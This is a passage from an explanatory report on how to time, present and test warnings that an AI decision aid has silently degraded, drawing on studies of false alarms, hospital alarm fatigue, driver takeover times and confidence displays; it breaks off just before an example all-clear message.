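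The threshold depends heavily on how well the user performs without the aid. If she scored 90% alone, the threshold would drop to 20%, and a fairly weak suspicion would justify switching to working alone. If she scored 72%, the threshold would rise to 92%. A hospital that trains its staff to work well without the aid can therefore act on earlier and less certain warnings.

Errors also differ in seriousness. A false alarm about its drone's classifier may lose a search team an hour, while a missed decline may leave someone stranded on a hillside. If the team counts a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it should be warned when the probability that the classifier has degraded exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

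### Rare faults produce mostly false warnings

The monitor's accuracy and how often the system degrades determine *p*, but they don't affect the threshold. Suppose the aid is degraded in 1 shift in 100. A sensitive monitor warns in 90% of degraded shifts and 5% of healthy ones. A strict monitor warns in 70% of degraded shifts and 0.2% of healthy ones. The table shows what to expect over 10,000 shifts of 100 cases each, if every warning comes at the start of a shift.

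| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 100 degraded shifts | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 healthy shifts | 495 | 20 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 15% | 78% |
| Result if the user switches at every warning | About 6,500 more errors | About 400 fewer errors |

The sensitive monitor detects more faults, but a user who followed its warnings would do much worse than one with no monitor. Healthy shifts are so common that even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct warnings.

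A warning that is 15% likely to be true is still informative, because the chance of a fault was only 1% before it. That is below the 60% needed for switching but may well justify a closer look. If a second check has the same error rates as the sensitive monitor and errs independently of it, 81 true warnings and about 25 false ones will pass both, so 77% of those warnings will be true. The pair also catches more faults than the strict monitor does, but it requires a second check in about one shift in 17.

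The sensitive monitor's warnings would justify switching without a second check if a miss were more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That would be true for the search team but not for the image sorter.

The base rate of silent degradation is often the least certain number in the calculation, because people can't count the cases they didn't notice. If it is 1 shift in 1,000, only 26% of the strict monitor's warnings are true, and the user should no longer switch in response to a warning without checking it first.

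### Crying wolf

This arithmetic assumes that people respond to the hundredth warning as they did to the first. But after too many false alarms, people may respond to later ones slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the "cry-wolf effect".

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of false alarms and misses. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alarms gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other had 32 misses and no false alarms.

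The students who got false alarms took 1.91 seconds on average to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for those whose alarm missed failures and 0.82 seconds for those with no alarm. They were also worse than the group with no alarm at telling failures from normal readings. But they agreed with 93% of the true alarms, which suggests they were checking the gauge before answering rather than ignoring the alarm.

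False alarms also hurt performance on the joystick task while the alarm was silent. Students given false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, because it never missed, but they steered worse during the silences than students with the perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may come to regard the whole device as unreliable. Misses had a narrower effect. Students whose alarm missed events watched the gauge more, which hurt their steering, but on the rare occasions when the alarm sounded they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm.

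Each group had only eight students. The group with false alarms heard 72 alarms and the group with misses heard 8, so some of the harm may have come from the interruptions themselves. Failures were also far more common than they would be in most jobs.

Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 real-world alerts that two aircraft might come too close, 47% of which were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not ignore more alerts or respond more slowly to true ones, and aircraft did not come too close more often.

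The students' experiment had almost the same share of false alarms, 44%, so the share alone can't explain why false alarms did so much damage there. The controllers were probably less affected because they were already watching the aircraft. They often responded before the alert, so it seldom told them anything new, and they could check on the radar whether it was true. If so, operators who can check a degradation warning quickly will tolerate more false ones. Comparisons between facilities can mislead, though, because a facility with many false alerts may also have more experienced staff or easier traffic.

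### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals show what can happen when each device has its own alarm and nobody tracks the total. In *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*, Tronstad, Flaws and colleagues (2023) counted 600,452 alarms from patient monitors over 31 days in a 27-bed Australian intensive care unit. Staff acted on 5% of them. With estimated ventilator alarms included, a new alarm began at each occupied bed every 69 seconds.

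The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2014) recorded monitor data on 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. Physician's Weekly reports more than 2.5 million alarms, including silent ones, and 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The hospital had already restricted sound to the alarms it considered clinically important. About 89% of the alarms for irregular heart rhythms were false.

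Alarm fatigue is a loss of sensitivity to alarms that leads staff to respond late, badly or not at all. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* links it to staff mistrusting alarms and turning them down or off. A nurse with alarm fatigue may therefore miss a true alarm even from a device that has never given a false one.

The counts don't prove that fatigue is why staff don't respond, because staff can have good reasons to leave an alarm alone. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites the international standard for medical alarms, which defines an alarm as actionable if someone is expected to intervene within a time window set by the alarm's priority. An alarm can be true without being actionable, for instance when a patient's blood pressure dips briefly as a nurse turns her over. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms* describes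 a study that observed nine nurses on a children's ward for 61 hours. The nurses decided not to respond to 67% of alarms, and the reason they gave most often was that the situation was reassuring, for example because a medical team was already in the room.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms. It still seems prudent to assume, as most people in the field do, that more alarms make alarm fatigue worse.

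These alarms all concern patients, whereas a degradation warning concerns the equipment. A warning that comes twice a year is too rare to numb staff by repetition, but they would hear it in a room where each bed produces about 1,250 other alarms a day at the Australian rate. False alarms also add up across programs. If a hospital runs twenty AI programs and each one's monitor gives a false alarm in 5% of shifts, staff will get about one false alarm per shift on average. The hospital therefore needs a limit on false alarms for the whole ward, which the supplier of a single program can't set.

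### Alarms that state a likelihood

An engineer can set both a sensitive limit and a strict one, and give each its own signal. Psychologists call this a likelihood alarm. A yellow signal might mean "possibly degraded, check" and a red one "probably degraded, switch". People can then save their full response for the warnings most likely to be true.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared an ordinary two-stage alarm, which is either silent or sounding, with three-stage and four-stage alarms (silence counts as a stage). People made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage alarm.

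In a later experiment by the same researchers, *Do we really need more stages*, 60 students ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm assessed a new container of product every six seconds. About 30% of the containers were faulty, and the students couldn't check any of them. They had learned beforehand how often each signal was right.

| Alarm | How often each signal was right |
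|---|---|
| Sensitive, one signal | 43% |
| Strict, one signal | 69% |
| Three stages | 29% (yellow), 88% (red) |
| Four stages | 18% (yellow), 50% (amber), 88% (red) |

The students with the strict alarm let the fewest faulty containers through, although their alarm missed more of them than the sensitive one did. The published accuracy figures imply that the sensitive alarm sounded for about 97% of faulty containers and the strict one for about 73%. But most students with the sensitive alarm responded to only some of its alerts. Someone who responds to 43% of those alerts, the share that are correct, will catch about 42% of the faults. The students with the strict alarm responded to nearly every alert, so they caught about 73%.

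The four-stage alarm also beat the sensitive one, while the three-stage alarm had no statistically reliable advantage. Ten of the 14 students with four stages ignored most of the yellow signals, and half responded to nearly all of the amber ones, so many were in effect treating the four stages as two. The main argument against likelihood alarms is that people may not use the extra detail, in which case a strict alarm is simpler and works at least as well.

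However, the experiment's scoring favoured the strict alarm. Students lost two points for any wrong decision, whether they repaired a good container or let a faulty one pass. With equal penalties, the threshold rule is to act on an alert only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The sensitive alarm was right 43% of the time, so students would have lost fewer points by ignoring it altogether. The strict alarm, at 69%, was above the threshold. Those who ignored yellow alerts and obeyed red ones were also following the rule.

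If a missed fault had cost 20 times as much as an unnecessary repair, it would have been worth making repairs even on yellow signals, and the strict alarm would have missed too many faults. The results therefore support setting the limit according to how serious a missed fault is compared with a false alarm, which will sometimes mean a strict alarm and sometimes a sensitive one. A likelihood alarm makes most sense when people have a quick intermediate response, such as rereading a few images. The students could only repair a container or leave it alone, so they had little use for a middle stage.

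### Certainty takes time

A later warning can be more certain because it is based on more cases. Suppose the image-sorting aid is either degraded or healthy for the whole shift, and staff learn the right answers immediately. The table shows how well a single check would perform at different points in the shift, again assuming the aid is degraded in 1 shift in 100.

| Cases seen | Errors that trigger a warning | Degraded shifts caught | Healthy shifts with a false alarm | Warnings that are true |
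|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 or more | 85% | 8.6% | 9% |
| 20 | 4 or more | 89% | 1.6% | 36% |
| 40 | 7 or more | 98% | 0.3% | 74% |

Only the check after 40 cases passes the 60% threshold, and by then a user who has followed a degraded aid can expect to have made four more errors than if she had worked alone. Monitoring hospital patients for signs of decline involves a similar trade-off between early warning and false alarms. According to *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors, algorithmic scores may give earlier warning, but few of their warnings are correct. Sounding an alarm only if an abnormal reading persists avoids false alarms from brief changes but delays the warning.

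An early, uncertain notice can be useful if responding to it takes little effort. After 20 cases, the user could find the manual checklist or ask a colleague not to leave yet. If the warning after 40 cases confirms the fault, she can switch to manual work at once.

A warning must come early enough for a person to notice it, understand the situation and act before harm becomes unavoidable. Researchers on automated driving call the time between the warning and that point the time budget. In a hospital, acting may mean calling in a second radiologist, which takes hours. Researchers have measured shorter response times most thoroughly in cars.

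### Taking back the wheel

In highly automated driving, the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator of a German motorway. Some drove by hand, some watched the automation drive, and others read articles or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove at 120 km/h. The table shows how long it took 90% of the heavily distracted drivers to complete each step.

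| Step after the request | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds | 100–130 metres |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds | 200–230 metres |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds | 230–270 metres |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds | 400–500 metres |

By these figures, a driver can be in control for several seconds before finding out how fast the car is going or what is behind it. A test that measures only the time until the automation is switched off would still count this as a successful takeover.

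The car in this study warned drivers of every situation it couldn't handle and never gave a false alarm, and the drivers knew this. If false alarms slow drivers as they slowed the students in Dixon and colleagues' study, a real car with a less reliable warning would need to give drivers more time. Even with the reliable warning, one driver in ten was slower than the times in the table.

### Why fast takeovers can be bad ones

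Average takeover times vary widely between experiments. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, analysed 129 studies and cite averages from 0.87 seconds, when drivers had to brake for a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when the car counted down from 60. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had taken over before in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

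These differences partly reflect how much time the drivers had. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found that drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average in studies that gave them 3 seconds, and in 3.04 seconds in studies that gave them 7. Another found that people with more time took over later but better. Quick takeovers don't show that a short warning is enough, because the short warning may have forced drivers to act before they understood the situation.

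Drivers can put their hands on the wheel quickly after a request to take over because the request is enough to prompt that action. They also need to know what they would have learned by watching the road for the past minute, such as which lane is free or that the lorry behind is too close. They have to gather this information themselves, and it comes too late if they are already braking. Recovering control can take even longer. In another simulator experiment, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off, whether or not they could predict when it would.

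Kuehn and colleagues warn against judging a driver's takeover by its speed alone. A test should also record how hard the driver braked, how close the car came to others, and whether the driver looked before acting. Similarly, a radiologist who starts reading images within a minute of a warning has taken over on time, but she may still do it badly if nobody tells her that the program has already filtered out forty images she now needs to see.

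People who have only been watching automation are slower to take over, and the National Academies committee warns that the problem grows as the automation becomes more reliable. An improvement that halves the number of handovers may therefore make each one slower and worse. The committee cites evidence that regular periods of manual work preserve skill and engagement, but a driver who has practiced still has to check what is in the next lane when taking over.

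### The UN's ten seconds

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars that keep their lane and their distance without the driver's attention. When such a car reaches a limit, it issues a "transition demand", which asks the driver to take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least 10 seconds after the demand before it begins a manoeuvre to stop safely, though after a severe fault it may begin at once.

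Ten seconds is longer than the 7 to 8 seconds that most distracted drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' study took to switch off the automation, but shorter than the 12 to 15 seconds they took to check the mirror and speedometer. Under the rule, the automation keeps control until the driver takes it or the car stops, so an unprepared driver isn't forced to take over at the tenth second. The remaining danger is that a driver switches the automation off after 7 seconds and only then starts to look around.

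The original version applied up to 60 km/h, and amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. A car covers about 170 metres in ten seconds at the lower speed and 360 at the higher.

UNECE also requires the car's own screens to stop showing anything unrelated to driving as soon as the car issues the takeover demand. This removes one distraction, but the car can't control a phone in the driver's hand, and Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices delay takeovers.

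A car can give ten seconds' notice only if it can predict when it will reach its limits. It can predict a motorway exit from the map, but not a sudden camera failure. After a sudden fault, the system has to degrade gracefully, which means it keeps operating with reduced function long enough for the driver to take over. A system that can't do this should not depend on a person to handle its failures.

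### When a warning should wait

An alarm can also interrupt someone at a bad time. McDermott and colleagues have the automation decide when to interrupt, while the National Academies committee lists how to avoid untimely interruptions among the questions that still need research. Designers therefore have principles for timing alarms but few measurements.

The harm from waiting is easier to estimate. Suppose the strict monitor warns that the image-sorting aid is 78% likely to be degraded when its user, who sorts four images a minute, has two minutes, or eight images, left in a batch. Compared with working alone, following the aid for the rest of the batch adds 0.8 errors if it is degraded and prevents 1.2 if it is healthy. On average, waiting therefore adds 0.78 × 0.8 − 0.22 × 1.2, or about 0.36 errors. If an interruption now would make her lose her place and mislabel two images, the warning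 should wait until the end of the batch.

When to warn depends on how much harm an error could do and whether the user is sorting images at the time. If misreading one of the eight images could send a patient home with a collapsed lung, even an expected third of an error is too much, and the warning should come at once. If the user is on the telephone and not sorting, a delay does no harm, so the warning should appear when she returns, before her next image.

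When a program acts without its supervisor, her being busy is no reason to delay a warning. An X-ray filter that marks images as normal, for example, keeps making mistakes while she is away from the screen. It may be possible to have the filter hold its results until she is free, which would stop the harm without interrupting her.

Even a sensible delay needs a limit, because a busy shift may contain no natural break and a program that waits for one could hold a warning until morning. The designer should set a latest time for each kind of warning, based on how much harm can build up before then. The program should deliver the warning at the first break or at that time, whichever comes sooner. All-clears and warnings of minor declines can wait until the task ends, but a warning that a sensor needed for the task has failed should arrive before then.

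## How designers present a warning

Even a well-timed warning is useful only if it changes what the operator does next. Designers must choose whether to show the system's overall reliability or its current confidence, whether to display this permanently or only when something changes, and whether to describe the problem or recommend an action. Smaller choices include whether to use a number, a word, a colour or a sound. Psychologists have found mixed results when testing many of these options in simulated cockpits and drone flights and, more recently, with AI advisers.

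### Overall reliability or present confidence

When ice forms on an aircraft in flight, the pilot needs to know where it is, because recovering from a tail stall takes nearly the opposite actions to recovering from a wing stall. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and respond to ice. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

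The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), a dissertation that discusses the experiment, reports that the updated display covered the current trial and the four before it. The other pilots had only the overall accuracy figure of 70%, which never changed and so could not help them work out which answers were wrong. They made twice as many errors and followed the aid more often when they shouldn't have, especially when they were busy.

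This display worked with confidence values that predicted the aid's accuracy well. A degraded model may be unable to supply such values, because the fault that makes its answers less accurate can also make its confidence values less reliable.

The 30 instructor pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and all of them missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display had not demanded extra attention. Price objects that if everyone misses the failure, the two displays can't be compared on this measure. The result is still worrying for anyone designing a degradation signal, because watching the panel was part of the pilots' task.

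Price also ran an experiment that compared several kinds of confidence display with none. People chose prescription drug plans with the help of automated advice. Those who saw the system's confidence neither trusted the advice differently nor made better decisions than those who didn't. Price suspects that they judged the advice by its track record instead.

A confidence display can also change behaviour without improving results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted advice more often when the AI was confident, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. If an AI and its user are both 60% accurate on the AI's low-confidence cases, rejecting its advice on those cases does not improve accuracy.

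### Describing the problem or recommending an action

A status display describes the situation ("ice likely on the tail"), while a command display recommends an action ("raise the flaps"). Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared the two. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine: one had a status display, one had a command display and one had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time.

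Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

If those rates held on every approach, an aid with accuracy *a* would lead to an average stall rate of

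18% × *a* + 89% × (1 − *a*)

At 95% accuracy this comes to about 22%, which is better than flying without the aid. At 70% accuracy it is about 39%, which is worse. The aid stops being useful at about 83% accuracy, so if its accuracy fell from 95% to 70% without the pilot being told, it would make flying more dangerous.

Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A pilot who reads "ice likely on the tail" still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as if the tail were iced. Sarter and Schroeder therefore prefer status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, whose team included Sarter, make an exception for an imminent stall, when a command may be better even if it might be wrong, because the pilot has no time to diagnose the problem.

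A degradation warning can recommend an action as well as describe the problem, as long as the action does little harm if the warning is false. For example, a warning about an image classifier could ask the user to check the next few images herself, which takes a minute if the classifier is working properly, whereas switching it off unnecessarily could do far more harm.

### A permanent display or a timely cue

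Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, asked online volunteers to fly a simulated drone along a route and look for potholes. At each checkpoint they could let the drone inspect the road automatically or examine the picture themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm darkened the picture, and the reliability of automatic inspection fell to 50%. A gauge in the corner of the screen showed this reliability throughout. The experimenters had told the volunteers that people examining the picture were right 75% of the time on average, but volunteers who did so in the storm were right about 86% of the time.

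One group had only the gauge. The other four also received a cue, but only when they seemed to trust the drone too much, meaning that they chose automatic inspection in the storm and had done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. The cue came just after they pressed the button.

| Cue | Manual inspections before the storm | Manual inspections in the storm | Correct reports in the storm |
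|---|---|---|---|
| None (gauge only) | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Volunteers who had only the gauge inspected by hand slightly more often in the storm than before it, but the increase could be chance. All four groups with cues inspected by hand significantly more often in the storm, but only the written message produced significantly more manual inspections than the gauge alone. The message also made people better at telling damaged roads from sound ones, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

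The differences in correct reports were not statistically significant. Still, the 72% is close to the 73% expected from the extra manual inspections (0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50%). The groups had only 18 to 29 people each because 78 of the 194 volunteers flew off the route and did not finish.

The users were very different, which may explain why the gauge failed while McGuirl and Sarter's continuous display worked. McGuirl and Sarter's instructor pilots flew 28 approaches and could feel how the aircraft responded to each decision. The drone volunteers had a few minutes, never learned the right answers, and had to compare the gauge with their own unmeasured skill.

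In the drone experiment, people carried on as before when the thunder and the gauge signalled a change. The cue appeared when they relied on the degraded function, and it came back if they did so again. A designer can copy this by showing the warning when an operator is about to use a doubtful result. Such reminders are tolerable during a short storm, but over a fault that lasts a week they could become one more alarm that people learn to ignore. This approach also requires evidence that the person would do better than the machine, a condition that Okamura and Yamada could arrange in their simulator but a hospital would have to measure.

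Constant displays also take effort to watch. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) gives this as a reason for the growing interest in cues that appear selectively. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, reports on a helmet display for pilots whose aircraft flies itself in a dogfight. One symbol showed whether the automation assessed the aircraft as offensive, neutral or defensive. Pilots found it useful, but some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The automation revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display so that people could follow it.

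*Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), a research agenda for data visualisation, calls for compact charts of how a model's performance changes over time. It recommends keeping them unobtrusive because people come to a model to use it, not to read cautions. Designers could provide a small permanent marker that opens such a chart on request, and interrupt operators only when they are relying on the part of the system that has degraded.

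### Words, colours, sounds and touch

The written message did best in the drone experiment, but it was also the only cue that mentioned the participant's choice, so the result doesn't prove that words work better than pictures or sounds. The tone played over thunder and drone noise, and the triangle was easy to see but didn't suggest what to do. Okamura and Yamada tentatively advise that a cue should be noticeable in its surroundings and point to the next possible action.

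In a visually busy job, the best way to get someone's attention may differ from the best way to explain the problem. Bragg and colleagues surveyed 386 regional airline pilots and found that 93% detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't see the tail, and they have to suspect ice before they look. The researchers' proposed display therefore includes a strip across the pilot's forward view, which appears abruptly and can extend to surround the affected instrument. The researchers also tested vibration with 24 pilots and found it a promising way to convey icing information without giving them more to read.

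Designers need to choose colours carefully because a colour's meaning depends on context. In Spain and Bliss (2009), *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, a red bar meant that an aid was 75% confident it had found an enemy target. On a degradation display, people would more naturally take red to mean that the aid was unreliable. A label next to the colour prevents this confusion and helps people who can't distinguish red from green.

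### How people read a confidence figure

Spain and Bliss's experiment shows that people easily turn a probability into a yes or a no. Forty-one students saw a simulated radar image for one second, then an aid's estimate that the chance of a target was 25%, 50% or 75%. The estimates were accurate. When the images were poor, students reported a target in 81% of the empty images that the aid had marked 75%, compared with 57% of empty images without the aid.

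If an image is too poor to help, someone who reports a target every time the estimate is 75% will be right three times in four, and no other strategy does better. The students' false reports, which Spain and Bliss describe as a drawback of showing confidence, were therefore reasonable if false reports and missed targets were equally bad. In a real targeting system, where a false report could lead to a death, 75% confidence should prompt a check.

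Students responded differently to the same number depending on whether the experimenters had described the aid as highly advanced or obsolete. When poor images were marked 50%, students with the "expert" aid reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images, compared with 12.8 for those with the "novice" aid. A warning from a product with an impressive name may have to be blunter to have the same effect.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, measured how people interpret an AI system's confidence before and after they gain experience with it. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right, going by its stated confidence, and learned the truth after each of 50 trials. Li and Steyvers describe people's judgements with the formula

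log[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)]

where *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the probability that the person thinks it is right. The number *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. At the start *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* averaged 0.69. With those values, a person treats a stated confidence of 90% as 89%, but 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%. A beginner will therefore tend to take a low confidence figure less seriously than it deserves.

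With practice, people learned to correct for a consistently overconfident AI. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with a well-calibrated AI. People had far more trouble when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy in that group rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of its members failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

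This result is encouraging for AI systems that are steadily overconfident, but less so for those that degrade. Each participant's AI kept the same relation between confidence and accuracy throughout, whereas a degrading system changes it after people have learned it. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, which few radiologists do. In a randomised experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's and could stay there after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback on their decisions weakened the effect.

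Some people take little notice of what they learn about an AI's reliability. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time were only 49.8% accurate after seeing its answers. They would have done much better by copying the AI if it performed as described. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict when people would switch their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining an AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor the reliance they reported. But people were slightly less confident when the AI was less certain, averaging about 5.6 instead of 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

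Vague caution can make people reject good advice along with bad. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study in which people accepted fewer of an AI's answers when the wording was hedged, but were no more accurate. But in *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while explanations had little effect on how much they relied on it.

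The safest figure to show in a degradation signal is probably one that a monitor has measured on recent cases, along with the number of cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes testing whether measured reliability calibrates people's trust better than an AI agent's own statements of confidence. Until someone runs that test, the main reason to prefer the measured figure is that a fault in the model can't inflate it.

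### Workload and expertise

Busy people have less attention for a display and more reason to accept whatever the machine suggests, as the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study did under heavy workload. A warning that people have to interpret may therefore work well in a quiet test but fail on a crowded ward. The designer can shorten the warning to one line and let people open the figures when they have time.

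Experts may be hard to influence, whether an AI's advice is right or wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) looked at dermatologists who disagreed with an AI. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. A warning would do these doctors little good, because they hardly used the AI's advice and so would not be harmed much if it got worse.

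In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI aid suggested the correct diagnosis but only 40% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy, and the effect of wrong advice depended on whether they had finished their training. Trainees and specialists may therefore need different warnings, or at least a test that reports their results separately.

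Self-confidence may matter as much as skill. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in an initial answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Someone who is confident and wrong will gain little from hearing that the system is working normally. An unsure user may keep following the system after a warning because she doubts she can do better. Seeing her own recent accuracy next to the system's would help her.

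### Rewriting "performance may vary"

An operator learns nothing from a banner reading "Performance may vary" on the targeting system that is 98% accurate in dry weather and 93% in rain. "Accuracy reduced to 93% in rain" would be better, but 93% still sounds high, even though the system makes three and a half times as many errors as in dry weather. The operator also can't tell from this warning which results to doubt.

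A designer needs to know what kinds of errors make up the total. Suppose that 20 images in every 100 contain a vehicle. In dry weather the system misses one of the 20 and reports one vehicle that isn't there, so it gets 98 images right. In rain it misses six of the 20 and again reports one that isn't there, so it gets 93 right. Its reports of a vehicle are almost as reliable in rain as in dry weather, but about 1 in 14 of its "no vehicle" results is wrong, compared with 1 in 80 in dry weather.

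The new message could read:

A warning can include the cause of the problem, its effect on performance, what the operator should do, and when to expect an update. For example, a warning could report that it has been raining at the target since 14:10 and that the system now misses about 3 in 10 vehicles, based on tests in similar rain, compared with the normal 1 in 20. It could then instruct operators to look at the images themselves before reporting an area clear, and to confirm "vehicle" results as usual. The next update would come at 14:40, or sooner if the rain changes.

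The first line gives the cause and the effect because a busy operator may read nothing else. The message uses the proportion of vehicles missed because the 1 in 14 figure would be wrong wherever vehicles are rarer or more common. If the rain report is mistaken, an operator who follows the recommendation loses only time. The message includes the time of the next update, 14:40, so that the operator doesn't have to wonder whether an old message still applies. If no update arrives by then, the display should change to "unknown".

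After the operator acknowledges the message, it can shrink to a small rain symbol. If she later starts to report an area clear without opening its images, a reminder should appear next to the button: "12 images not checked. The system misses more vehicles in rain." Like the successful cue in the drone experiment, the reminder refers to what she is about to do.

The test figures apply only to the kind of rain engineers tested the system in. In a heavier storm, the message should say that the miss rate is unknown, because 3 in 10 would be a guess. If the operator has to take over the search completely, she also needs to know which areas remain and which images nobody has checked. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues advise designers to make such transfers clear, allow time for preparation, and include the background the person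 needs. They also warn that too much information distracts people, so the message shouldn't explain how rain scatters light.

### Testing the message with users

A designer could show the message to a few operators and ask them what is wrong, which results are affected and what they would do. Their answers would reveal confusing wording, but not whether operators would act on the warning during a search. To test that, operators need to work through a realistic task that begins in dry weather and turns wet without the experimenters telling them.

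One group in the test should see no message, a second the old banner, and a third the new message. Price's null result shows why the first group is needed. Without it, the designer might find that people do equally well with both versions and never learn that neither helps.

The designer could record what people do using two measures adapted from *Adjust for Trust* (2025). Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people switch to after first choosing something else, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones that they reject. A good message reduces over-reliance in rain without raising under-reliance much. If people also stop believing correct reports of vehicles, the message has made them too cautious.

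These measures require people to answer before they see the AI's answer, which can change the result. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues, lists asking people to decide first as one way to make them think harder about an AI's advice. That might be a good way to run a degraded system, but in a test of the message it would make all three groups more careful and could hide the difference between them. For the targeting system, it is better to record whether operators open the images with missed vehicles before reporting an area clear.

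Suppose 30% of operators respond as intended to the old banner and the designer hopes for 60% with the new message. A test that counts one result per operator needs about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. Many of the experiments on warnings had smaller groups, so some may have found no effect because they had too few participants.

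If the message fails, the designer needs to know where it failed. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes people whose stated beliefs don't change after new evidence, people whose beliefs change too little, and people whose beliefs change but whose reliance stays the same. Asking operators during the test how many vehicles they think the system misses would separate these cases. An operator who still answers "1 in 20" may not have seen the message, so it needs to be more noticeable. A brighter colour won't help an operator who answers "3 in 10" but checks nothing, because that operator may lack time or a convenient way to open the images.

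The test should also include a false report of rain, to measure how much work a mistaken warning causes, and a return to dry weather, to see whether people start using the system normally again.

### Announcing recovery

The warning also needs an all-clear. For the targeting system, it could read:

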